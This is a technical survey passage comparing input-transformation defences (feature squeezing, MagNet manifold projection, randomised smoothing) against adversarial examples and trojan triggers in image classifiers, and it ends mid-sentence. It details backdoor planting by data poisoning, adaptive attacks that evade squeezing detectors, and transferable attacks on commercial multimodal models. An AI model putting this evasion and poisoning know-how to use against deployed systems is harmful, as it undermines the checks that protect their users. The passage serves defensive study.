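# Input transformation defences against adversarial examples and trojan triggers: randomised smoothing, feature squeezing and manifold projection compared

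## Adversarial examples, trojan triggers and the idea of cleaning the input

An input transformation defence changes an image before a machine-learning model classifies it. The change might be added noise, a coarser set of colours, or a pass through a second network that has learned what ordinary images look like. The aim is to disrupt any pattern an attacker has put into the image while leaving enough content for the model to recognise. A user can add this step to a model that somebody else trained, without retraining the model or knowing whether anyone has attacked it.

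Researchers first built these defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly at test time so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies them. They later tried the same defences on trojan, or backdoored, models, which behave normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input.

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the common CIFAR-10 benchmark, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes training as a search for the parameters that minimise a loss, which measures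 how far the predictions fall from the correct labels on the training images. The training algorithm computes gradients to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss. An attacker can also use gradients, with the parameters fixed, to find how to change the pixels to alter the prediction. An attacker who controls training can instead optimise the parameters for a different goal.

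### Changing the input to fool an honest model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes a classifier *f* output a chosen wrong label *l*:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the L2 length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all *n* values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for deep networks in general. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss on the label *l*, and searched for a weight at which the model assigned *l* to the changed image.

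They succeeded on every network and every image they tried, with changes that were hard to see. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the network labelled every altered image shown in the paper as an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, summarised the result on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by saying that the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

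On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51 per cent. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits. If they are right, adding random noise to an adversarial example might well move it out of its pocket, which is roughly the aim of defending with noise.

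Some adversarial examples that fool one network also fool another. Examples computed against one small digit classifier made a similar classifier err on 20.3 per cent of images, while somewhat larger Gaussian noise caused it no errors. An attacker may therefore have some success without access to the exact model.

Much later work turns the problem round: it fixes a budget for the change and asks for the most damaging input within it. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write this as

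$$x^* = \arg\min_{\|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x, t; \theta_\circ)$$

where $x_\circ$ is the original image, *t* the class the attacker wants, $\theta_\circ$ the fixed parameters of the honest model and $\ell$ the loss. The L-infinity distance $\|x - x_\circ\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so every value may move by up to ε. A standard way to solve it is projected gradient descent: take a gradient step on the pixels, pull the result back inside the budget, and repeat. Other budgets are possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for L2, for L-infinity and for L0, which counts how many values have changed at all.

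### Planting a trigger in the model

A trojan attack starts before the victim has a model. Gu and colleagues describe a user who either pays an outside party to train a network or downloads an existing one. The user tests it on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a threshold. The attacker therefore wants a network that passes this test and misbehaves only when the trigger is present. They demonstrated the attack with a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 per cent, so a user who tested it only on images without such stickers would not notice the problem.

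An attacker can plant a trojan trigger without full control of training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, without knowing the model or the other images. Their trigger then worked more than 90 per cent of the time. They also used physical objects as triggers, including a pair of shop-bought reading glasses. The system recognised different people wearing the glasses as the target person, from several camera angles, but a different pair had no effect.

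NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks (2025) that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An input transformation might stop a backdoor attack because the attacker, however they corrupted the model, still has to put the trigger in an input image.

Most image triggers are patterns that the attacker pastes or blends onto the picture. Let *p* be the pattern, *m* a mask that is 1 where the pattern sits and 0 elsewhere, and α the transparency, between 0 and 1. The trigger input is

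$$x^* = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)p]$$

where ⊙ means multiplication value by value. Outside the mask the image stays as it was. Inside it, each value becomes a mixture of image and pattern: α = 0 gives an opaque sticker and α = 1 gives no trigger at all. Subtracting *x* from both sides leaves a change of $(1-\alpha)\,m\odot(p-x)$, so the same trigger disturbs an image more where the pattern contrasts with what was there before.

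(The published conventions are confusing. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TROJANZOO*, a paper that presents a software platform for comparing trojan attacks and defences, print the formula with the mask reversed and with α as the weight on the pattern, which would make α an opacity. In their experiments α = 0 is the opaque trigger. The slip may come from their code: in the documentation of trojanvision, the library behind the platform, the alpha parameter is the mark's opacity. The formula above follows the experiments. It also matches *A Tale of Evil Twins*, where Pang and colleagues set the weight of the pattern to one minus the transparency.)

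The attacker's problem now covers the model as well as the input. Writing *r* for the whole trigger (mask, transparency and pattern) and $x \oplus r$ for the trigger input, Pang and colleagues in the TrojanZoo paper pose what amounts to this problem:

$$\min_{r,\,f} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i\oplus r),\,t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r\in R,\; f\in F$$

The average is taken over *N* reference images $x_1$ to $x_N$, so the same trigger has to work on all of them, whereas an attacker making adversarial examples can compute a new perturbation for each image. The set *R* contains the triggers that are inconspicuous enough, and *F* contains the models whose outputs on clean images differ from an honest model's by at most δ on average. The simplest attacks fix the trigger in advance and train only the model, by adding inputs that carry the trigger and are labelled *t* to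 the training data. Stronger attacks optimise the trigger and the model together.

A trojan attacker has the advantage of choosing the pattern, and can pick an unremarkable one. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with earlier work that used stickers to fool a sign classifier that had not been trojaned. In that work, the attacker had to use whatever pattern the computation produced.

### Efficacy, fidelity and specificity

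In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang and colleagues put both attacks into a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{x_i'} \; \ell(x_i', t_i; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon, \quad D(\theta,\theta_\circ)\le\delta$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the images that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, $x_i'$ is the altered version of each and $t_i$ is the class the attacker wants for it. $D(\theta,\theta_\circ)$ is the average difference between the outputs of the altered model and the original on a reference set of inputs. The loss measures efficacy, or whether the model outputs $t_i$. The budget ε controls fidelity, or how closely the attacked input resembles the original, and the budget δ controls specificity, or how far the model's behaviour on all other inputs stays unchanged. Setting δ = 0 leaves the model unchanged and gives an adversarial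 example, while ε = 0 gives a poisoned model that misclassifies an unaltered image. A trojan attack with a trigger uses both budgets.

Pang and colleagues argue that no attacker can fully achieve success, fidelity and specificity at once. If fidelity and specificity were both perfect, the input would be the original image and the model would be the unmodified one, so the prediction would not change. A successful attack must therefore alter the input or the model.

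This is close to a tautology, and it shouldn't reassure a defender much, because the side effects of poisoning a model can be tiny. Poisoning a CIFAR-10 model to misclassify a chosen, unaltered image with 90 per cent confidence reduced accuracy on other images by an average of 0.12 per cent. Changing both the input and the model slightly reduces the side effects further. On traffic signs, adding 5 per cent of the input change that a pure adversarial attack needs removed about half of the side effects of a pure poisoning attack.

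Experiments usually measure efficacy by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. With ten classes, a rate near 10 per cent means that the trigger has no effect. The proxy for specificity is the drop in clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, relative to a model without a trojan. Evaluations of defences need to report both numbers, because replacing every image with a grey rectangle would stop the trigger but make the classifier useless. A low attack success rate also doesn't imply that the model's answers are correct. A defended model that classifies the stickered stop sign as a yield sign is still wrong, even though the attack counts as a failure.

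### The premise of high fidelity, and a second premise

Input transformations exploit fidelity. If the attacker has kept *x\** close to *x*, the two images should have in common whatever the classifier needs, and a transformation that keeps the common part and discards the rest should bring back the right answer. In the TrojanZoo paper, Pang and colleagues give this premise a different form for each of three defences:

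- Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and combines the predictions, assumes that *x* and *x\** share their surrounding class boundaries.
- Downsampling followed by upsampling, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, assumes that they share their high-level features.
- Manifold projection assumes that they share their projection onto the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural images supposedly lie. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, learns an approximation of that region.

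Visual resemblance supports some of these assumptions better than others. It best supports the one about high-level features, which are closest to what people judge by eye. It says less about class boundaries, because these depend on the model, and in a trojan attack the attacker shaped the model. Two images can look alike while the model classifies the inputs around them very differently, because it was trained to treat the trigger as decisive. The manifold assumption suits computed pixel noise, which looks like nothing a camera would record and so gives projection something to remove, but it is less secure for physical triggers. A note stuck to a stop sign is an ordinary thing to photograph, and whether it falls off the learned manifold depends on the photographs used to train the autoencoder.

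Cleaning the input also requires the hostile pattern to be brittle, so that a mild change destroys it. This premise is separate from fidelity, which implies only that the right answer is still recoverable from the attacked image, not that blurring or noise will destroy the pattern before it destroys the content. In the TrojanZoo paper, Pang and colleagues mention brittleness only in passing, when they describe downsampling and write that the trigger is "typically not perturbation-tolerant".

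The brittleness premise has some support for adversarial examples, because the attacker fitted the perturbation to exact pixel values and one fixed network, and the MNIST noise comparison suggests that directions that fool the network are rare. The premise looks weaker for triggers, because the model has learned the pattern from many examples, and the attacker can include shifted or blurred copies among them. The reading-glasses trigger used by Chen and colleagues already worked from different angles, which change the pixels much more than a mild blur does. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial inputs, because recognising some property of an input and treating it specially is "within the intended use case of a neural network". They didn't test this argument, but they identified the right disagreement, which is whether a trigger is a fragile accident or a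 feature the network has properly learned.

How fragile a trigger is probably depends on the attack. If the attacker did not plan for blurring, the model may respond only to an exact pattern in an exact place, and that trigger could be as fragile as any adversarial perturbation. Very faint triggers also tend to be weak, so high fidelity and fragility can go together in simple attacks, though they don't have to.

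### Two senses of "small"

Both kinds of attack keep the change to the image small, but the word means different things in the two cases. Take a 32×32 colour image with values in [0,1]. A common L-infinity budget for adversarial examples is 8/255, about 0.031. If every one of the 3,072 values moves by that much, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Now paste on an opaque 3×3 patch, the default size in trojanvision. It touches 27 values and leaves the other 3,045 alone, but each of the 27 can move by as much as 1, so the L2 length can reach √27, about 5.2. (The real figure depends on the picture. A white patch on mid-grey comes to about 2.6, and on a white background to nothing.)

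| Change to the image | Values altered | Largest single change | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Opaque 3×3 patch | 27 | up to 1 | up to 5.20 |
| 3×3 patch, α = 0.8 | 27 | up to 0.2 | up to 1.04 |
| One opaque pixel | 3 | up to 1 | up to 1.73 |

No single distance is enough to rank these changes by size. The faint patch is smaller in L2 than the spread-out perturbation, but its largest single change can be more than six times as big. One opaque pixel has almost exactly the same maximum L2 length as a change to the entire image.

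A transformation can therefore work against one threat and fail against the other. Rounding each colour to a few levels can erase changes of 0.031, but it leaves an opaque white square unchanged. Averaging neighbouring pixels may dilute a single bright dot but do little to a faint pattern across the whole picture. A guarantee that covers all changes up to some L2 length has the opposite weakness to an L-infinity guarantee. It may cover a faint patch but not an opaque one, although both occupy the same nine pixels.

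### Attackers who know about the defence

Whether a transformation works as a defence depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between them. In work on input transformations, grey-box usually means that the attacker knows the classifier but not the parameters of the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST holds that new defences need to be tested against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attackers but later failed against better ones.

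The two kinds of attacker adapt to an input transformation at different times. Someone making adversarial examples can wait until the defence is running, then search for a perturbation that defeats the transformation and the classifier together. Someone planting a trojan has to guess the transformation before the model changes hands, and train the model on trigger inputs that have already gone through it. A wrong guess is hard to correct afterwards, though the attacker may still be able to alter the trigger. Both attackers exploit brittleness, and the attacked image can look as much like the original as it did before they adapted.

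## Feature squeezing: fewer colours and blurred pixels

A digital image usually holds more detail than a classifier needs. People can recognise a photograph in black and white, and a handwritten digit is as legible in two tones as in 256 shades of grey. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that this spare detail gives an attacker room to build adversarial examples, and that a defender can remove much of it by "squeezing" the image into a coarser version. Their three squeezers round the colours, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and average patches that look alike.

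*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a detector that runs the classifier on both the raw image and the squeezed one, and rejects the input if the two predictions differ too much. The paper advises against relying on a single squeezer to clean the input, because an attacker can exploit it. For example, if the squeezer turns every pixel black or white with a cutoff of 0.5, an attacker can send an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but squeezing turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The detector should catch this, because the classifier's predictions on the two images would hardly agree.

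### Rounding the colours

Bit-depth reduction to *i* bits takes a value *v* between 0 and 1, multiplies it by $2^i-1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by $2^i-1$ again:

$$s_i(v)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}$$

The result is still between 0 and 1, so the classifier can take it without modification. One bit leaves two levels, and four bits leave sixteen for each colour channel. Xu and colleagues found 4-bit colour images hard to tell from the usual 8-bit ones by eye, though coarser rounding was visible.

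Rounding pixel values to 4 bits either erases a small change or enlarges it. On the 0-to-255 scale, neighbouring 4-bit levels are 17 apart, and a pixel at 120 rounds to 119. If an attacker raises it to 124, it still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 128, just past the boundary at 127.5, it rounds to 136, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

So rounding doesn't shrink a perturbation on average. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels and the attacker shifts each one by 4, about 4 in 17 will cross a boundary and jump by 17, so the mean shift is still 4. The attacker does lose control over which pixels change, which should weaken a finely tuned perturbation more than a crude one that pushes every pixel in a harmful direction.

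Reducing colour depth works well on MNIST digits because most of their pixels are close to black or white. With 1-bit rounding, a change of 0.3 has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

### Blurring with medians and similar patches

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. It removes isolated specks well and mostly preserves edges. A 2×2 window holds four values, so it has two middle ones. Xu and colleagues arbitrarily chose the higher.

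That choice matters for small patterns. With the higher middle value, the output is white whenever at least two of the four pixels are white. A lone white pixel on black never meets this condition, so the filter deletes it. A 3×3 white block overlaps sixteen window positions. The four at the corners contain one white pixel each and come out black, while the other twelve contain at least two and come out white. The block has grown from 9 white pixels to 12. Had Xu and colleagues taken the lower middle value, only 4 would have survived, and 4 is also what remains of a 3×3 black block on white under the rule they did use. (A 3×3 window leaves a plus sign of 5 pixels in either case.)

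Non-local means, the third squeezer, searches a larger area around each small patch for similar patches and replaces the patch with a weighted average of them. If the perturbation behaves like noise with a mean of zero, averaging tends to cancel it out while keeping the structure that the patches share. The label "13-3-2" means a 13×13 search area, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues did not use this filter on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

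They designed all this for adversarial examples, but the pixel arithmetic applies to trojan triggers as well. An opaque black or white sticker survives rounding, and although the 2×2 median filter would delete a one-pixel trigger, it enlarges a 3×3 white patch. If the trigger survives squeezing in a form that the trojan model recognises, the model outputs the attacker's class both times and the detector finds no disagreement. (Downsampling followed by upsampling, the variant in the TrojanZoo paper, is a relative of these squeezers.)

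### Detection by disagreement

A classifier *g* outputs a list of class probabilities. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the list for the raw image and the list for the squeezed one, which is their L1 distance:

$$\text{score}(x)=\|g(x)-g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of a different class afterwards. Half the score is the probability that has moved between classes. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest of their scores, on the assumption that different squeezers disrupt different attacks. The disadvantage is that the squeezer that damages a clean image most then determines its score.

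The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, at a value that no more than 5 per cent of them exceed. For the final MNIST detector this gave 0.0029, because squeezing hardly affects the classifier's predictions on digits. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so squeezing can shift up to 57 per cent of the probability between classes on an adversarial image without setting off an alarm.

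### Results against attackers who did not know

Xu and colleagues generated adversarial examples with eleven attacks, using 100 correctly classified seed images from each dataset. Three attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong class would do:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the same amount in one step.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats smaller steps of the same kind.
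- DeepFool looks for the nearest class boundary.

The other eight came from four targeted attacks, each with two choices of target class. Three were the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attacks for L2, L-infinity and L0. The fourth was JSMA, which, like the L0 attack, changes only a few pixels. All eleven ran on CIFAR-10, ten on MNIST and nine on ImageNet. The attackers had full access to the classifier but did not know about the squeezing.

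Before testing the detector, Xu and colleagues measured how often the classifier gave the right answer on squeezed images. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Squeezer | FGSM | CW, L2 | CW, L0 | All eleven attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 0% | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| 4-bit colour | 21% | 84% | 7% | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| 2×2 median | 38% | 87% | 88% | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 27% | 84% | 11% | 53.00% | 91.18% |

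(The two CW columns are for one of the two target classes.) Rounding does little against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot, while the median filter removes most of them. The median filter is the best single squeezer by a wide margin, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. This loss is another reason to use squeezing for detection, where the system can still output its prediction on the raw image if the input passes.

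The best joint detectors caught 98.2 per cent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 per cent on ImageNet. Their false positive rates were 4.0, 4.9 and 8.3 per cent, so the usual summary of "about 5 per cent" understates the ImageNet rate. The detection rates are also slightly inflated, because Xu and colleagues picked the combination of squeezers that did best against these same attacks. A false positive rate of 5 per cent is high for a system that sees few attacks. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector raises about 49 false alarms for every adversarial input.

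Detection rates for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught 98 to 100 per cent of the CW examples but only 21 per cent of the FGSM ones and 55 per cent of the BIM ones. On ImageNet, it caught 43 per cent of the FGSM examples and 64 per cent of the BIM ones. This surprised Xu and colleagues, since FGSM and BIM are two of the oldest and simplest attacks, and they suspected that the cause was the attacks' larger perturbations. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM on CIFAR-10, whose changes were smaller than those of the L-infinity CW attack both in L2 length and in the largest single change. Another possible reason is that CW attacks search for the smallest change that reaches a set level of confidence, which leaves little margin when squeezing disturbs the example, whereas FGSM and BIM use their allowed perturbation even when a smaller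 one would be enough.

Squeezing also combines well with adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on adversarial examples. An MNIST model adversarially trained only on budgets up to 0.3 fell to 14.8 per cent accuracy under a strong iterative attack with a budget of 0.4. An ordinary model with 1-bit rounding kept 87.6 per cent, and the two defences together kept 94.2 per cent. These attackers did not know about the rounding either.

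### What happened when attackers adapted

An attacker who knows about the detector needs a wrong prediction on the raw image and nearly the same wrong prediction on every squeezed version. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built an attack to do this. They started from the objective of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot J(F(x'),y)$$

As in the sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised, *c* weighs the size of the change against a penalty, here *J*, which falls as the classifier *F* moves away from the correct label *y*. To beat the median filter, He and colleagues made the filter part of *F*, so that the gradient took it into account. Rounding is more awkward, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was and the gradient is zero. They computed the gradient without the rounding step, checked after every update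 whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and restarted several times from random points. (BPDA, a later and more general technique, handles such steps in a similar way.)

For the joint detector, they weighted the gradients from the raw and median-filtered images equally and left rounding out of the gradient. They kept only images whose score, including rounding, was below 0.3076. Xu and colleagues, who later ran the code, describe the modified objective as adding a penalty on the L1 distance between the predictions.

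The attack on the joint detector worked on every image. On CIFAR-10, the successful adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so the detector rated them as less suspicious than the originals. The 2×2 median filter, the best single squeezer in the earlier tests, did not force the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The average L2 change was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it. On MNIST, a 5×5 median filter made the attack easier, reducing the average change from 1.38 to 0.61.

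Rounding did force larger changes. Fooling the CIFAR-10 classifier after 3-bit rounding took an average distance of 0.945, yet evading the joint detector, which included the same rounding, took only 0.601. An image that evades the joint detector will nearly always also fool the classifier after rounding, so 0.945 can't have been the real minimum. He and colleagues' distances are probably best read as upper limits on what an attacker needs.

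In the conference version of their paper, Xu and colleagues responded to He and colleagues, who had attacked an earlier detector with a much looser threshold. Against the final MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029 and used a different classifier, the same attack succeeded on 68 per cent of images when any wrong class counted as success, and on 44 and 24 per cent for the two kinds of target. Xu and colleagues did not test the attack on their final CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code.

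Their main reply was that the adaptive attack could change any pixel by any amount, and many of the resulting digits looked unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. They argued that anyone can force a misclassification with unlimited changes, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of robustness. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit in MNIST papers, success fell to 1 per cent for the untargeted attack and to zero for the targeted ones.

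This point has some merit, but the clipping test is weak evidence. The attack minimised L2 distance without limiting the change per pixel to 0.3, so clipping its output shows little about an attack designed for that limit. Xu and colleagues also did not apply this limit to every attack in their main experiment. FGSM and BIM had a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, but the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.66 to 0.73 in the L2 CW examples, and the L0 examples had changes of almost 1.

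They also tried making the detector unpredictable by choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random around 0.5. The three success rates fell to 17, 16 and 8 per cent. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to 47, 35 and 29 per cent, with still larger distortions.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, found that the attacker did not need to model the squeezers at all. The CW attack, in its targeted form, contains the term

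$$f(x,t)=\max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x)-Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

where $Z_j(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class *j*, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and *t* is the target. Minimising *f* pushes the target's score above all others until it leads by κ. The original squeezing experiments had used κ = 10. Sharma and Chen raised it, so that the wrong class won by enough to survive the squeezing. They did the same with EAD, a variant of the CW attack that also penalises the L1 size of the change and so tends to alter fewer pixels. For an iterative form of FGSM they raised the budget ε instead.

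They used the same pretrained classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and on CIFAR-10 they used the full three-squeezer detector. Against it, the CW attack's untargeted success rate rose from 32 per cent at κ = 10 to 78 per cent at κ = 30 and 96 per cent at κ = 50. The high detection rates in the original paper therefore depended heavily on how strong those attacks were. The table gives untargeted results for the attacks on joint detectors.

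| Attack | Joint detector | Success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | MNIST, early threshold | 100% | 4.76 |
| Same attack, run by Xu and colleagues | MNIST, final | 68% | 2.80 |
| Sharma and Chen, EAD at κ = 30 | MNIST, final | 95% | 3.26 |
| He and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 3-bit and 2×2 median | 100% | 0.60 |
| Sharma and Chen, CW at κ = 50 | CIFAR-10, final | 96% | 1.42 |

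Whether the changes are acceptable on MNIST is partly a matter of taste. Sharma and Chen describe the EAD digits as having "minimal visual distortion", although the largest change to a single pixel is close to 1, and they concede that the iterative FGSM digits are clearly distorted. The objection about visible distortion is much weaker on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 attacks in the table make changes with an L2 length below 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every value, though the CW attack changes its most altered value by 0.13 on average. He and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 changes imperceptible.

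### Squeezers in 2025 and 2026

Feature squeezing is now mostly a baseline for testing newer attacks and detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, compares its method with feature squeezing that uses a 2×2 median filter and the same L1 score.

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, tested feature squeezing as a detector on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. It caught 100 per cent of projected gradient descent examples, 5 per cent of FGSM examples and 14 per cent of CW examples. Li and Shoukry were presenting a rival detector, so they had little reason to tune feature squeezing carefully. Still, it remained weak against FGSM, and the earlier near-perfect detection of CW attacks did not carry over to their set-up.

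As a cleaning step, squeezing still lowers attack success, but not by enough. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a black-box attack on CIFAR-10 that succeeds 45 per cent of the time after bit-depth reduction. Much larger systems are vulnerable too. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues attacked six commercial image-and-text models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They computed each perturbation on five open models, with a budget of 16/255, and counted an attack as successful when the commercial model's description of the altered image matched its description of a chosen target image.

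With no defence, the attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time on average, across 100 image pairs per model. Rounding to 4 bits reduced this to 77.8 per cent, and a 3×3 median filter reduced it to 60.5 per cent. Rounding would be expected to have a small effect, because the 4-bit levels are 17 apart and a shift of 16 moves a pixel value to a different level in about 16 cases out of 17. Jia and colleagues trained their perturbations to withstand changes of brightness and white balance, but not these squeezers, so an attack trained against the median filter could succeed more often than 60.5 per cent of the time.

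The standard for testing detectors has also risen since 2017. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) say that a credible evaluation must attack each detector directly through its own score, include attacks the detector has not seen, and check that every perturbation stays within its limit. They did not test feature squeezing, but their results suggest how hard detection is even for a detector designed for adaptive attackers. They trained a second network to check the classifier's answers, using adversarial examples aimed at both networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, about 57 per cent of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the second network. With a CW-type L2 attack, about 96 per cent did.

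## MagNet: projecting inputs onto a learned data manifold

Feature squeezing coarsens every image by the same fixed rule. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) tried to learn a more selective rule from data. They trained small autoencoders on clean images, used them to reject inputs that looked unlike the training set, and passed the rest through an autoencoder before classification. They hoped its output would be a similar natural image without the attacker's changes.

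### Natural images as a thin surface

A 32×32 colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Under the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Moving along the surface makes realistic changes to an image, such as turning a car slightly or darkening the sky, while moving off it adds things like independent noise in each pixel.

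Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the data manifold. The images in a CIFAR-10 class have about 10 dimensions by one measure, which counts the directions in which a set of images varies substantially, and about 20 by another. The researchers then searched from random noise for images that an ordinary classifier assigned to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. Those images had about 3,060 dimensions by the first measure. If the region that a network labels "cat" nearly fills the space, every photograph of a dog is close to part of that region, and most routes to it lead off the manifold.

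Early defenders relied on the intuition, stated in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), that a perturbation that makes no meaningful change to an image must push it off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on artificial images with an exactly known manifold. They generated letters by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that this process could produce, which was almost always the original. A perfect projector might therefore have undone these attacks, although the search kept the correct letter and font fixed, so it could not have landed on the wrong letter.

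### Learning the surface from clean images

An autoencoder *ae* consists of an encoder, which turns an image into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. The basic training loss is the average distance between each clean image and its reconstruction. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to the input. With squared error, the loss is then

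$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|x_i-ae(x_i+\epsilon_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is fresh random noise. The noise matters because a network that simply copies its input would score perfectly without it and would remove nothing. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder could have come close to copying. It had three small convolutional layers and no pooling, so its hidden layers held as many values as the image itself. With noise in the input, copying leaves the noise in the output and raises the loss.

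Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what an ideal network would learn from this loss, given unlimited capacity and data. If the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the best reconstruction is approximately

$$r(x)\approx x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x)$$

where *p* is the probability density of the training data. The gradient points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the network moves each input a short way towards more typical images. Along the manifold the density changes slowly and the input hardly moves, while off the manifold the density falls steeply and the pull back is strong. The training involves no adversarial examples, which is why Meng and Chen expected the defence to work against attacks they had not seen. But the network has only learned to remove random noise, and an attacker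 can look for perturbations that it handles badly.

### What projection removes

If the manifold is roughly flat near the image *x*, any perturbation δ splits into a part along it and a part at right angles to it, $\delta=\delta_\parallel+\delta_\perp$. A perfect projection *P* removes only the second part:

$$P(x+\delta)=x+\delta_\parallel$$

For example, suppose images have three grey pixels, and natural images always have three equal values. Projection then replaces each pixel with the average of the three. If an attacker adds (0.10, −0.04, 0.00) to the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the part of the perturbation along the manifold is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and the part off it is (0.08, −0.06, −0.02). Projection removes the second part and gives (0.52, 0.52, 0.52). This image is still slightly brighter than the original, so a classifier with a class boundary at 0.51 would still assign it a different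 class.

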